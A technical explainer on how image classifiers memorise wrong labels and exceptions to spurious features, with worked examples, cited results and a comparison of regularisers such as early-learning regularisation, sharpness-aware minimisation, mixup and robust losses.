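The type of noise matters most for models that average over similar examples. Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a cow by a vote among the 15 most similar training photos, all of cows. If 20% of cows are labelled camel, most of the 15 labels are wrong only 0.4% of the time. At 40%, this rises to 21%. If those 40% of errors were spread over nine other classes, the true class would lose the vote well under 1% of the time. It also matters whether the errors are independent. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal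 Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, 2024) studies networks with binary weights that fit every label. With 10% independent errors, their error is about 18% on equally noisy labels, or 10% on clean ones. For errors that follow an arbitrary pattern, the guarantee is only that the error on noisy labels stays below about 28%.

Model size predicts harm mainly through how far the model is from the interpolation threshold. A model barely large enough to fit its labels is the worst choice, and a much larger one is usually safer. Depth also seems to help, based on evidence from Boncoraglio and Zdeborová.

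The effect of data per class is less certain. Kou and colleagues' ratio is proportional to n, which suggests that a class with a tenth of the photos needs a signal about 1.8 times as strong for the same protection. This is an extrapolation, because their theorem assumes balanced classes. Mallinar and colleagues' results also suggest that beyond some point more data stops helping unless the labels improve.

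A developer can compare candidate models without checked labels by training each one on two separate halves of the data and counting how often the two copies disagree on unlabelled photos. Nikolaou used this disagreement to estimate expressed information and choose among overparameterised models on 15 real datasets with label noise. The gap between the chosen models and the best available one was 60% smaller than when models were chosen on a held-out set. The method fails when a candidate is too simple for the task or when errors concentrate on one class, because the two copies can then make the same mistake.

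Measuring the harm directly takes a few hundred photos with checked labels and some extra training runs. Suppose a random check suggests that 5% of the training labels are wrong. The developer retrains the model twice, once with errors of the same kind added to another 5% of the training photos and once with errors added to another 10%. If accuracy on the checked photos is 90% with the original labels, 86% with 5% more errors and 82% with 10% more, each percentage point of wrong labels lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points, so the existing errors probably lower it by about 4 points. If accuracy barely changes as errors are added, correcting more labels is unlikely to raise it much.

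## Detecting memorisation that hides reliance on a spurious feature

Correcting wrong labels does not remove every harmful kind of memorisation, because a model can also memorise correctly labelled photos that a shortcut would misclassify. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 photos of cows and camels. In 950 of them the animal stands on the usual background for its class, grass for cows and sand for camels. The other 50 are exceptions, such as a cow on sand. The model can reach 100% training accuracy by using only the background to classify the 950 usual photos and memorising the 50 exceptions.

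The table compares this model with one that recognises the animal itself 95% of the time, on any background, and memorises the 50 training examples it would otherwise get wrong.

| Accuracy | Background rule | Recognises the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Training photos | 100% | 100% |
| Held-out photos from the same source | 95% | 95% |
| Held-out photos with the usual background | 100% | 95% |
| Held-out photos with the unusual background | 0% | 95% |

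Both models have a five-point gap between training and held-out accuracy, so their average memorisation scores are also the same. To tell them apart, the developer has to split the held-out photos by background. The models differ by far the most on the exceptions.

### Core, spurious and example-specific features

Bayat and colleagues study this problem in a model with two classes, y = 1 for cows and y = −1 for camels, and two backgrounds, a = 1 for grass and a = −1 for sand. The background matches the class with probability ρ in the training data and with probability 0.5 in the test data. Each input has three parts:

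- The core feature is a number that varies around y and stands for the animal.
- The spurious feature is a number that varies around a, multiplied by a scale γ, and stands for the background.
- The example-specific features are d random numbers with standard deviation σ, unrelated to the animal or the background.

A large γ makes the background easier to learn. With γ = 5, as in their simulations, and the 1,000 photos above, a linear classifier starts by giving each label a probability of 0.5, so its error on every photo is 0.5. All 1,000 photos increase the weight on the animal, contributing a total of 500. For the background, the 950 usual photos contribute 475 and the exceptions subtract 25, leaving 450. But the background values are five times as large, so their weight grows five times as fast and each unit of weight has five times the effect on the score. The first step of training therefore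 changes the scores 25 × 450/500, or 22.5 times, as much through the background as through the animal.

The next table shows how the pulls change from there, assuming for simplicity that the model has not yet started to use the animal. The last two columns omit the factor of γ.

| Stage | One usual photo | One exception | Total towards the background | Total towards the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
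| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 450 | 500 |
| Model fits the background rule | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 95 |
| Model also memorises the exceptions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9 | 10 |

In the second row, the model gives the usual photos' labels a probability of 0.95 and the exceptions' labels 0.05. The background weight stops growing, but the gradient from every photo still pushes the model towards using the animal. Without example-specific features, this continues until the model uses the animal, since nothing else can lower the loss on the exceptions. With example-specific features, each exception also pushes the model towards using its own details, with a gradient 19 times as large as a usual photo's. Once the model has fitted the exceptions through those details, the gradient towards the animal almost disappears, and further training hardly changes what the model relies on. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut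 Solutions* (2025) describes the same sequence and stresses the first drop in the gradient towards the core feature, which happens when the loss on the usual examples flattens.

Bayat and colleagues prove the two outcomes for a linear classifier with a penalty λ on large weights. The theorem describes the limit in which the number of training points, n, grows and λ shrinks to zero, slowly enough that λ√n still grows. If ρ is above 0.501, the classifier fits every training point, and its predictions on new points are then as follows:

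- If σ shrinks to zero, the classifier relies only on the core feature and is right with a probability that approaches 1.
- If σ stays above some positive value, d is much larger than log n, and γ is much larger than σ√(d/m), where m is the number of usual training points, the classifier predicts the class that the background suggests with a probability that approaches 1. It is then right on only half of the test points.

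The condition on d makes the details of any two points nearly perpendicular. The condition on γ means that γ²m is much larger than σ²d, the typical squared length of one point's details. Training on the usual points then improves the fit to each of them far more through the background they share than through its own details, so the classifier fits them with the background rule.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) extend the first stage to extremely wide networks. They show that the network learns the spurious feature first if that feature's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the core feature's strength, where α is the share of usual points. During this period the expected loss is above 0.69 (ln 2) on every exception and below it on every usual point. They also trained an ordinary 50-layer network on the waterbirds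 data and fed it the bird and the background separately. Its outputs settled much earlier for the background alone than for the bird alone.

### Why memorising the exceptions can be the cheaper solution

An overparameterised model can fit its training data in many ways, some of which use the animal. Sagawa and colleagues explain why training often ends with a fit that does not use it. When a linear classifier can fit every label, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss approaches the direction of the minimum-norm solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training point a score of at least 1 for its label. Memorising a point adds to that sum, so this solution tends to memorise few points.

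In their model the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, as if the animal were often partly hidden but the background always clear. Suppose the core feature varies around y with a standard deviation of 1, the background feature is exactly 1 or −1, and each photo's own details have a squared length of 100. Raising one photo's score by s through its details then adds s²/100 to the sum of squares. The two extreme solutions for the 1,000 photos compare as follows:

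1. A weight of 1 on the background gives every usual photo a score of 1 and every exception a score of −1. Each exception needs 2 more, which adds 0.04. The sum of squares is 1 + 50 × 0.04 = 3.
2. A weight of 1 on the animal leaves half of all the photos below a score of 1. The squared shortfall averages 0.5 over the whole set. The sum of squares is 1 + 1,000 × 0.005 = 6.

The background solution has the smaller sum of squares, so it is selected. With 200 exceptions instead of 50, its sum would be 9 and the animal solution would be selected instead. Choosing the best weight in each case lowers the sums to 2.6 for the background solution with 50 exceptions, 5.0 for the animal solution and 6.7 for the background solution with 200 exceptions, so their order doesn't change.

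The same calculation suggests a further condition for Bayat and colleagues' theorem. With no noise in the core or spurious feature and γ = 5, the minimum-norm classifier for the 1,000 photos relies more on the background than on the animal only when the details have a squared length above about 220, a little over four times the number of exceptions. The theorem's stated conditions compare the details with the number of usual points but not with the number of exceptions. When there are many exceptions and little detail in each photo, learning the animal requires a smaller norm than memorising the exceptions.

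Sagawa and colleagues prove their own result for all classifiers that fit the data, including those that mix the two features. With enough example-specific features, the error on the worst group is at least two thirds. With no such features and extra weight on the exceptions, it is below a quarter. The theorem assumes at most one exception in about 2,000 points and at least 100 exceptions, so it applies only to datasets of more than 200,000 points. The evidence for more ordinary proportions of exceptions comes from simulations.

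Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers of increasing size on 3,000 artificial points, a tenth of them exceptions, with extra weight on the small groups. The lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the labels. For very large models it levelled off at around 55%, although their average error was lower. An overparameterised model had the lowest worst-group error when they either replaced the spurious feature with noise or made exceptions as common as usual points. Larger models also did not raise worst-group error when the spurious feature was noisier than the core one.

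Overparameterised networks also had higher worst-group test error in the image experiments. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and most blond people in the training data were women. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every label had more than 60%. On the waterbirds data, the best small model had an error of 26.6% and the best overparameterised one had 42.4%.

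A smaller model is not necessarily safer. The harm from larger size appeared when training gave extra weight to the small groups, and with ordinary training the worst-group error was high at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that, under ordinary training, larger models had the same or lower worst-group error, especially after pretraining. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that larger pretrained models often did better on the worst group when training balanced the classes. Model size is therefore a poor indicator of hidden reliance on a shortcut, so developers have to test for that reliance.

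### Where a network stores the exceptions

You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried to locate the memorised exceptions inside a network. They fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer convolutional network on the waterbirds data and looked for the channels that the exceptions depended on. A channel is a group of weights that detects one kind of pattern. They ranked the channels either by the size of their weights or by the size of the loss gradient for each group of images. They then set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured the change in accuracy on each group.

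With the gradient ranking, training accuracy changed by at most 11.96 percentage points for an exceptional group and 2.15 for a usual one. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when channels were chosen by the size of their weights.

| Channels set to zero | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test | Larger change in the two usual groups, training |
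|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 1.25 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7.15 | 0.31 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 10.72 | 0.31 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 0.94 |

For waterbirds on land, training accuracy changed much more than test accuracy, as we would expect if the channels hold details of particular training images. The pattern is less clear for landbirds on water, where test accuracy changed more than training accuracy when three channels were set to zero. Replacing the selected channels with small random values had similar effects to removing them. On CelebA, removing a single channel changed training accuracy by 10.24 points for the smallest group and by at most 4.85 for any other. You et al. also searched each layer separately and found such channels in many layers, including early ones.

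The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a change of 10.72 points is six images. The network had also fitted only some of the exceptions, with training accuracies of 69.6% on waterbirds on land and 47.8% on landbirds on water. Its test accuracies on these groups were 57.0% and 35.7%, so much of what it got right carried over to new images. Exceptions probably also lie closer to the boundary between the classes, so disturbing any important channel could change the predictions for more of them. The experiment supports the idea that a few channels matter unusually much for memorised exceptions, but it does not show that these channels store nothing else. For a developer, comparing accuracies is easier and more reliable.

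### Training and held-out accuracy by group

The developer first divides the photos into groups by class and suspected spurious feature, such as cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass, and then compares training and held-out accuracy in each group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy in any group.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this for three datasets after fine-tuning pretrained networks until they fitted the data. In the third, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction.

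| Dataset | Smallest group / training set | Worst-group training accuracy | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 / 4,795 | 100% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 / 162,770 | 99.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 / 206,175 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Neither training accuracy by group nor average test accuracy reveals reliance on the background, but a gap of 34 to 59 points between training and test accuracy in one group does. A classifier that used only the background would get almost every exception wrong, as the theorem predicts. These networks did better, so real networks seem to learn something about the bird as well.

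A developer who sees low training accuracy on the exceptions can detect the shortcut without needing held-out examples of them. In the same study, a network trained on the waterbirds data with ordinary training and early stopping had 7.1% training accuracy and 6.7% test accuracy on the worst group. It relied on the background at least as heavily as the fully trained network, but its training accuracy was low because it had not yet memorised the exceptions.

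Held-out sets usually contain too few exceptions. If 5% of the photos are exceptions, a held-out set of 200 has about ten. With 50 exceptions, an accuracy of 60% on them has a standard error of about 7 points, which is small enough to reveal gaps like those in the table. The developer can collect more exceptions or create them by pasting animals onto other backgrounds, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues did for the waterbirds data.

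A large gap can also have other causes, such as one group having more label errors or animals that are harder to see. The type of mistake helps tell these causes apart. If the model labels most held-out cows on sand as camels and hardly any as horses, the background is the likely cause. A more direct test is to run the model on the same animals with the background removed, or on backgrounds with no animal.

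### Self-influence by group

A gap in accuracy shows that a group does badly on new photos. To check whether the model memorised that group's training photos, the developer can compare their memorisation scores with those of the other groups, or use self-influence, which takes less compute. Bayat and colleagues estimated self-influence for the waterbirds training images. After ordinary training, the exceptions had higher values than the usual images of the same class. The difference was much smaller after their memorisation-aware training, which uses held-out predictions to adjust the loss.

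This comparison works for groups that the developer has already labelled, but it is much less reliable for finding the exceptions. In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) ranked training images by self-influence in several datasets with known shortcuts and flagged the top-ranked images, as many as there were exceptions. In most cases, fewer than 25% of the flagged images were exceptions. Their explanation is that an exception shares its core feature with the rest of its class. A model that has partly learned to recognise seagulls can therefore classify a seagull in a desert without having trained on that image, but it can't rely on shared features in this way to fit a mislabelled photo.

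Jung and colleagues achieved higher precision when they computed self-influence after only five epochs, on a model trained with a loss that favours easy examples. Such a model relies mainly on the shortcut, so self-influence measures how strongly an image contradicts the shortcut, not whether the final model has memorised it. Early self-influence is therefore suited to finding exceptions to the shortcut, and self-influence at the end of training is suited to checking whether the model has memorised a known group.

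### Finding the groups when nobody has labelled them

Often the developer does not know which feature is spurious. Cross-prediction between two models, each trained on half of the data, can then suggest the groups. The method rests on the idea that a model that relies on a shortcut will misclassify exceptions it has not trained on, even if it would fit them perfectly in training. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, use the following procedure:

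1. Assign each training photo at random to model A or model B, and train each model only on its own photos.
2. Throughout training, have each model predict the photos assigned to the other. If it predicts class j with probability p, change that photo's label to j with probability (p − 1/C) × C/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes.
3. Do this with several training settings and keep the pair of models with the most changed labels at the end.
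4. Mark a photo as a likely exception if either model misclassifies it according to its original label.

With two classes, if the other model is 95% sure that a cow on sand is a camel, the photo's label changes with probability 0.9. At 55% the probability is only 0.1, so an untrained model's uncertain guesses change few labels. The developer should discard the changed labels and both models after the diagnosis.

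Step 2 is necessary because ordinary models also learn something about the core feature. On the waterbirds data, an ordinary network classifies about 60% of the worst group correctly, so two such networks would leave many exceptions grouped with the usual photos. Changing the labels makes each model rely more on the shortcut. The method worked much less well when Pezeshki and colleagues left out either this step or the split into halves.

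On the waterbirds data, nearly all the changed labels belonged to the two smallest groups. Pezeshki and colleagues also trained models for robustness using the discovered groups in place of human group labels. Average worst-group accuracy across four datasets was 80.4% with the discovered groups and 80.6% with the human labels. On CIFAR-10, which has no group labels, the photos that both models classified correctly included planes against blue skies and deer on green land, while the misclassified photos were less typical. Each pair of models takes about as much compute as one ordinary training run, so total compute grows with the number of training settings tried in step 3.

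The procedure assumes that networks learn the spurious feature fastest. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on four datasets of coloured digits in which either shape or colour was the reliable feature. The table gives the test accuracy of ordinary training and of training on the discovered groups.

| Reliable feature | Ordinary training | Training on the discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
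| Shape, weaker link to the label | 37% | 71% |
| Shape, stronger link to the label | 67% | 82% |
| Colour, weaker link to the label | 75% | 40% |
| Colour, stronger link to the label | 85% | 57% |

When colour was the reliable feature, the procedure treated a correct rule as a shortcut. Some of these datasets have identical training data but differ in which feature is reliable, so no method could tell them apart from the training data alone. Someone who knows the task has to decide whether the feature that separates the two groups should matter.

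The marked photos will also include mislabelled photos and rare animals, because a model that has not trained on them usually gets those wrong too. To separate some of these cases, Fazla and Hashemi train two models and record each photo's cumulative loss in both. The first model's training gives extra weight to the photos with the lowest loss, so that it learns mainly the spurious feature. The second model's loss takes the first model's predictions into account, which pushes it towards the core feature. An ordinary cow on sand should have a high loss in the first run and a low one in the second. A Highland cow on grass and a camel on grass mislabelled as a cow should both have a low loss in the first run and a high one in the second, so the second loss does not distinguish rare photos from wrong labels.

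The developer can look at about 50 marked and 50 unmarked photos from each class. If most of the marked cows stand on sand and most of the unmarked ones on grass, the background is a candidate for the spurious feature. The developer can then label the background in the held-out photos and compare accuracy by group to measure how much the shortcut lowers accuracy on new photos.

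## Choosing a regulariser against wrong labels

Reviewing labels removes many errors, but a developer with a million photos can check only a small fraction. A regulariser can limit how many of the remaining wrong labels the model memorises. In an ordinary run, each photo contributes Jᵀ(p − y) to the gradient. Some regularisers change the gradient coefficient p − y, and others change the Jacobian J, which sets the directions in which a photo can move the parameters.

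Suppose a classifier has two classes, cow and camel, and gives each of two cow photos a 0.9 probability of being a cow. One photo is labelled cow and the other camel. With cross-entropy, the correctly labelled photo pulls the model towards cow with a strength of 0.1, and the mislabelled one pulls it towards camel with a strength of 0.9. The table lists both pulls for several other methods, and the number of correctly labelled photos that balance one mislabelled photo.

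| Method | Pull of the correctly labelled photo | Pull of the mislabelled photo | Correct photos needed per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Label smoothing, 10% | 0.05 | 0.85 | 17 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation, linear model | 0.23 | 0.96 | 4.1 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Early-learning regularisation, λ = 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

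### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues designed early-learning regularisation to preserve what a network learns before it starts to fit wrong labels. For each photo, the loss is

cross-entropy + λ ln(1 − ⟨p, t⟩).

The target t is a running average of the model's past predictions for that photo, and ⟨p, t⟩ is the sum over all classes of p_k × t_k. This sum is close to 1 when the prediction and the target put nearly all their probability on the same class. The logarithm is then strongly negative, so the loss is lower when the model keeps predicting what it predicted before. Each time the photo comes up in training, the target becomes β times its old value plus (1 − β) times the current prediction. With β = 0.7, the last ten predictions carry 97% of the weight.

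The gradient coefficient changes from p − y to p − y + λg, where the entry of g for class c is

g_c = p_c / (1 − ⟨p, t⟩) × Σ_k (t_k − t_c) p_k.

For the two photos of cows, let p = t = (0.9, 0.1) and λ = 2:

1. ⟨p, t⟩ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so 1 − ⟨p, t⟩ is 0.18.
2. The sum for cow is (0.1 − 0.9) × 0.1 = −0.08, so g is 0.9/0.18 × (−0.08) = −0.4.
3. λg is −0.8. The cow coefficient of the mislabelled photo falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and that of the correctly labelled photo goes from −0.1 to −0.9.

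The mislabelled photo now has little effect, and the model keeps learning about cows from the correctly labelled photo even though it already recognises that photo. Early stopping can't do this, because it ends learning from all photos at once. Without the logarithm, g would be only −0.07, and it would shrink further as the model became more confident.

With two classes and a target equal to the prediction, the true-class coefficient of a mislabelled photo simplifies to q − λ(2q − 1)/2, where q is the probability of the true class. Liu and colleagues used λ = 3 on CIFAR-10, which makes the coefficient zero at q = 0.75. If early learning has brought q above 0.75, the photo moves the model towards the true class in spite of its label. Below 0.75, the photo moves the model towards the wrong label, and the target gradually follows. The formula also treats a rare photo with a correct label like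 a mislabelled one, so if the model is 90% sure that a Highland cow is a horse, the regulariser works against the correct label, cow.

The table shows test accuracy for a 34-layer network. "Spread" errors go to any class, and "confusable" errors follow a fixed pattern between classes.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 40% spread | CIFAR-10, 80% spread | CIFAR-10, 40% confusable | CIFAR-100, 40% spread | CIFAR-100, 80% spread | CIFAR-100, 40% confusable |
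|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 53.8% | 80.1% | 48.2% | 18.1% | 42.7% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.1% | 64.1% | 76.7% | 61.8% | 29.2% | 47.2% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 89.2% | 73.9% | 90.1% | 68.3% | 29.8% | 73.3% |

Liu and colleagues took the first two rows from an earlier paper that used the same network and training procedure. The gain is largest for errors between easily confused classes, where generalised cross-entropy did worse than ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-10.

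Gains on real labelling errors are smaller. On Clothing1M, early-learning regularisation raised accuracy from 69.1% to 72.9%. A fuller version reached 74.8%, level with DivideMix. It averages the weights over training, uses two networks that supply each other's targets, and adds mixup. The fuller version and DivideMix did about equally well on WebVision, a set of photos from web searches, but when Liu and colleagues tested the same models on ImageNet photos of those classes, DivideMix scored 75.2% and the fuller version 70.3%.

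The additions help most when many labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise, a single network trained with the basic method reached 72.5% accuracy. Weight averaging alone raised this to 76.5%, mixup alone to 81.4%, and the two together to 87.2%. At 40% noise, all the additions combined gained less than three points.

Galatolo and colleagues replicated the basic method with up to 20% noise. At 20%, it raised accuracy from 72.3% to 84.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.8% to 71.1% on CIFAR-100. With the original CIFAR-100 labels, however, it lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 73.7%, possibly because it holds back correct labels that the network would have fitted late.

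### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed a training method that looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. One update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the batch's loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
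3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary step with the gradient from step 3.

The method's largest gains came with noisy labels, although it was not designed for them. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped labels, for a 32-layer network trained for 200 epochs.

| Share of flipped labels | Ordinary gradient descent | Mixup | Sharpness-aware minimisation |
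|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% |

Baek and colleagues explain the effect first for a linear model, using the version that computes a separate move in step 2 for every photo. The Jacobian of a linear model is just the input, so the move cannot change it. The move only lowers the photo's score for its own label, by C = ρ‖x‖. If the score was z, the photo's pull grows by a factor of

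(1 + e^z) / (1 + e^(z−C)).

Their lemma is that this factor increases with z, so it multiplies the pull of low-loss photos the most. With C = 1, the correctly labelled cow's pull rises from 0.10 to 0.23, while the mislabelled cow's rises only from 0.90 to 0.96. Among 100 photos of cows, 20 of them mislabelled, the pulls along the shared direction now balance when the model gives cow a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.80. As ρ grows without limit, every photo pulls with the same strength regardless of its loss, so the correct labels, which are the majority, determine the direction.

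Deep networks benefit for a different reason. Baek and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. The best test accuracy during training was 52.5% with ordinary gradient descent and 69.5% with the full method. They then applied the move in step 2 to only one factor of the gradient at a time. Applying it only to the coefficient p − y gave 54.1%, while applying it only to the Jacobian gave 69.2%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the Jacobian.

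For a two-layer linear network, they showed that moving the Jacobian is roughly the same as penalising large hidden-layer outputs and large last-layer weights. Small outputs keep the logits small, so the loss on correctly labelled photos never gets close to zero and these photos keep contributing to the gradient. Adding this penalty to ordinary gradient descent raised accuracy to 60.8%, which accounts for about half of the gain and leaves the rest unexplained.

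Sharpness-aware minimisation resists mislabelled photos even though it also strengthens their pull. Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, explain this by looking at individual parameters. Along a feature that both photos of cows share, the two pulls partly cancel. Compared with ordinary training, sharpness-aware minimisation raises the mislabelled photo's pull from 0.90 to 0.96, but it raises the correctly labelled photo's opposing pull from 0.10 to 0.23, so the net pull on the parameter towards camel falls from 0.80 to 0.73.

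Luong and colleagues then tested deep networks on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise. Sharpness-aware minimisation shrank 35–45% of the gradient's entries, and these entries increasingly matched the gradient of the mislabelled images. When the researchers restored the shrunken entries to their ordinary values, the network fitted nearly 80% of the wrong labels by the end of training, compared with about 30% with the unmodified method. Accuracy on correctly labelled images stayed about the same.

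In a linear model, the two explanations reduce to the same calculation. The effect there comes entirely from the coefficient, but Baek and colleagues found that the coefficient matters little in deep networks. The entries restored in the deep-network test included changes from both the coefficient and the Jacobian, so the shrinking that Luong and colleagues measured may come mostly from the Jacobian. An experiment that separates the two factors within the shrunken entries would settle whether it does.

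They also built a variant, SANER, that halves the gradient entries sharpness-aware minimisation has shrunk, without extra computation. With human labels, it raised accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100. These figures, like Baek and colleagues', are based on the best test accuracy in each run, which a developer could not identify without clean labels.

### Weight decay, dropout and mixup

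Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero, whatever the labels. It affects memorised details more than shared patterns because only one photo supports each detail. Consider a linear model whose loss is the average over n photos plus (μ/2)‖w‖². At the end of training, the weights along one photo's own details equal the photo's pull on them divided by nμ. With 50,000 photos and μ = 0.0005, nμ is 25. Suppose the shared features give a mislabelled cow photo a score of 2.2 in favour of cow, or a probability of 0.9. When the prediction flips, the photo's pull is 0.5, so its details need a squared length of at least 2.2 × 25/0.5 = 110 for the model to fit the wrong label. Ten times as much weight decay raises this to 1,100.

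Ordinary amounts of weight decay are too weak to prevent memorisation. Galatolo and colleagues' cross-entropy network fitted almost all its wrong labels despite a weight decay of 0.001. The strongest settings in Becker and colleagues' ImageNet runs nearly prevented memorisation, but strong weight decay can also push a network back towards the interpolation threshold.

Dropout sets a random share of units to zero in each update, which removes their entries from the Jacobian. If a few units carry the details of one photo, they are often missing when that photo comes up, so the network has to spread the details over many units. Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that well-tuned dropout could make random labels harder to fit without reducing accuracy on real data. Recent comparisons of methods for noisy labels tend to omit dropout, so it is unclear how it compares with newer methods.

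Mixup trains on blends of two photos, with the labels blended in the same proportion. Blending a mislabelled cow equally with a correctly labelled one gives the target (0.5, 0.5), so when the model gives cow a probability of 0.9, the cow coefficient is 0.4. This is the average of 0.9 and −0.1, so blending does not by itself weaken the wrong label's pull along shared features. It does make each photo's details fainter and combine them with a different partner's each time. The target also depends on the partner, so the details no longer reliably predict the wrong label. In Foret and colleagues' comparison, mixup raised accuracy by 8 points at 20% noise and by 44 at 80%, with almost no extra compute. They tried four blending strengths and reported the best result at each noise rate.

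### Label smoothing and robust losses

As *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) sets out, label smoothing replaces the 1 in the one-hot label with 1 − α + α/C and each 0 with α/C, where C is the number of classes. With two classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. When the model gives a correctly labelled photo's label a probability of 0.95, the gradient from that photo is zero, and above 0.95 the gradient lowers the probability. A mislabelled photo still has its lowest loss when the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.95. Smoothing therefore limits how confidently the model memorises labels but doesn't guarantee that it memorises fewer of them.

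Label smoothing can be useful for rare inputs, according to the theory in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021). The paper compares it with loss correction, which adjusts the loss using estimated error rates between classes. If an input appears only once and its label is wrong, loss correction leads the model to memorise that label, while smoothing offsets part of the error. Loss correction does better when most labels for an input are right. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) shows that smoothing pushes down the highest logit when the prediction matches the label but not when the prediction is wrong, which makes confidence less useful for telling right predictions from wrong ones. A developer who sends low-confidence predictions to a person for review should therefore avoid smoothing.

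Logit clipping, from *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022), limits the Euclidean norm of the logit vector. With two classes and a maximum norm of 2, the highest possible probability is 0.944. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to each clipped logit therefore has a magnitude of at least 0.056 on correctly labelled examples, and the loss on a mislabelled example cannot exceed 2.9.

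Robust losses give less weight than cross-entropy to labels to which the model assigns low probability. Mean absolute error, scaled to 1 − p_l for a photo with label l, multiplies the cross-entropy gradient coefficient p − y by p_l, the probability of the label. Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p_l^q)/q, multiplies it by p_l^q instead. It behaves like cross-entropy when q is near 0 and equals mean absolute error when q is 1. With the common choice q = 0.7, the mislabelled cow's pull falls from 0.90 to 0.18.

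Mean absolute error also has a guarantee. It is symmetric, meaning that its values for all C possible labels of a photo add up to a constant. If a share η of labels is wrong and the errors spread evenly, the expected loss on the noisy labels is

(1 − ηC/(C − 1)) × loss on the true label + a constant.

The factor in brackets links noisy error to true error on a held-out set. As long as it is positive, the same classifier minimises both losses over the whole population. An overparameterised network can still fit the wrong labels in a finite training set, because doing so also brings mean absolute error to zero. Training with this loss is also slow. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so each example's gradient starts at about a hundredth of its strength under cross-entropy.

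Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, compared many such losses, including two of their own. Their losses combine a term that treats each class separately with one that compares the label with each other class in pairs. They expect that overfitting to one wrong label also raises the probabilities of unrelated classes, and the second term is meant to resist this. The table shows test accuracy.

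| Loss | CIFAR-100, original labels | CIFAR-10, 40% spread | CIFAR-10N, 9% | CIFAR-10N, 40% | CIFAR-100N | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.4% | 58.1% | 85.1% | 61.8% | 49.7% | 68.0% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 64.6% | 82.3% | 87.3% | 75.3% | 51.6% | 69.1% |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 29.5% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 65.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| Normalised plus reverse cross-entropy | 68.0% | 85.9% | 89.0% | 79.8% | 55.1% | 69.6% |
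| Hu and Ma's quadratic loss | 71.5% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 81.8% | 59.8% | 69.9% |

Normalised cross-entropy divides the loss for the given label by the sum of the losses for all labels, which makes it symmetric. Training with a loss that has this guarantee can reduce accuracy, and normalised cross-entropy lost 42 points on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. Adding reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of prediction and label, recovers most of that accuracy. Hu and Ma also found that accuracy with generalised cross-entropy rises quickly, then levels off or falls as the network fits the wrong labels.

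Cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise reaches 58% accuracy in their experiments, 69% in Foret and colleagues' and 82% in Liu and colleagues'. The networks and the ways of reporting accuracy differ, so gains are comparable only within one paper.

### Starting from a pretrained network

The best loss that Hu and Ma tried on Clothing1M gained only about two points over cross-entropy, and they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining changes the Jacobian before any wrong label can affect it. If photos of cows already have similar representations, the direction they share is strong from the first update, and the model relies less on the details of each photo.

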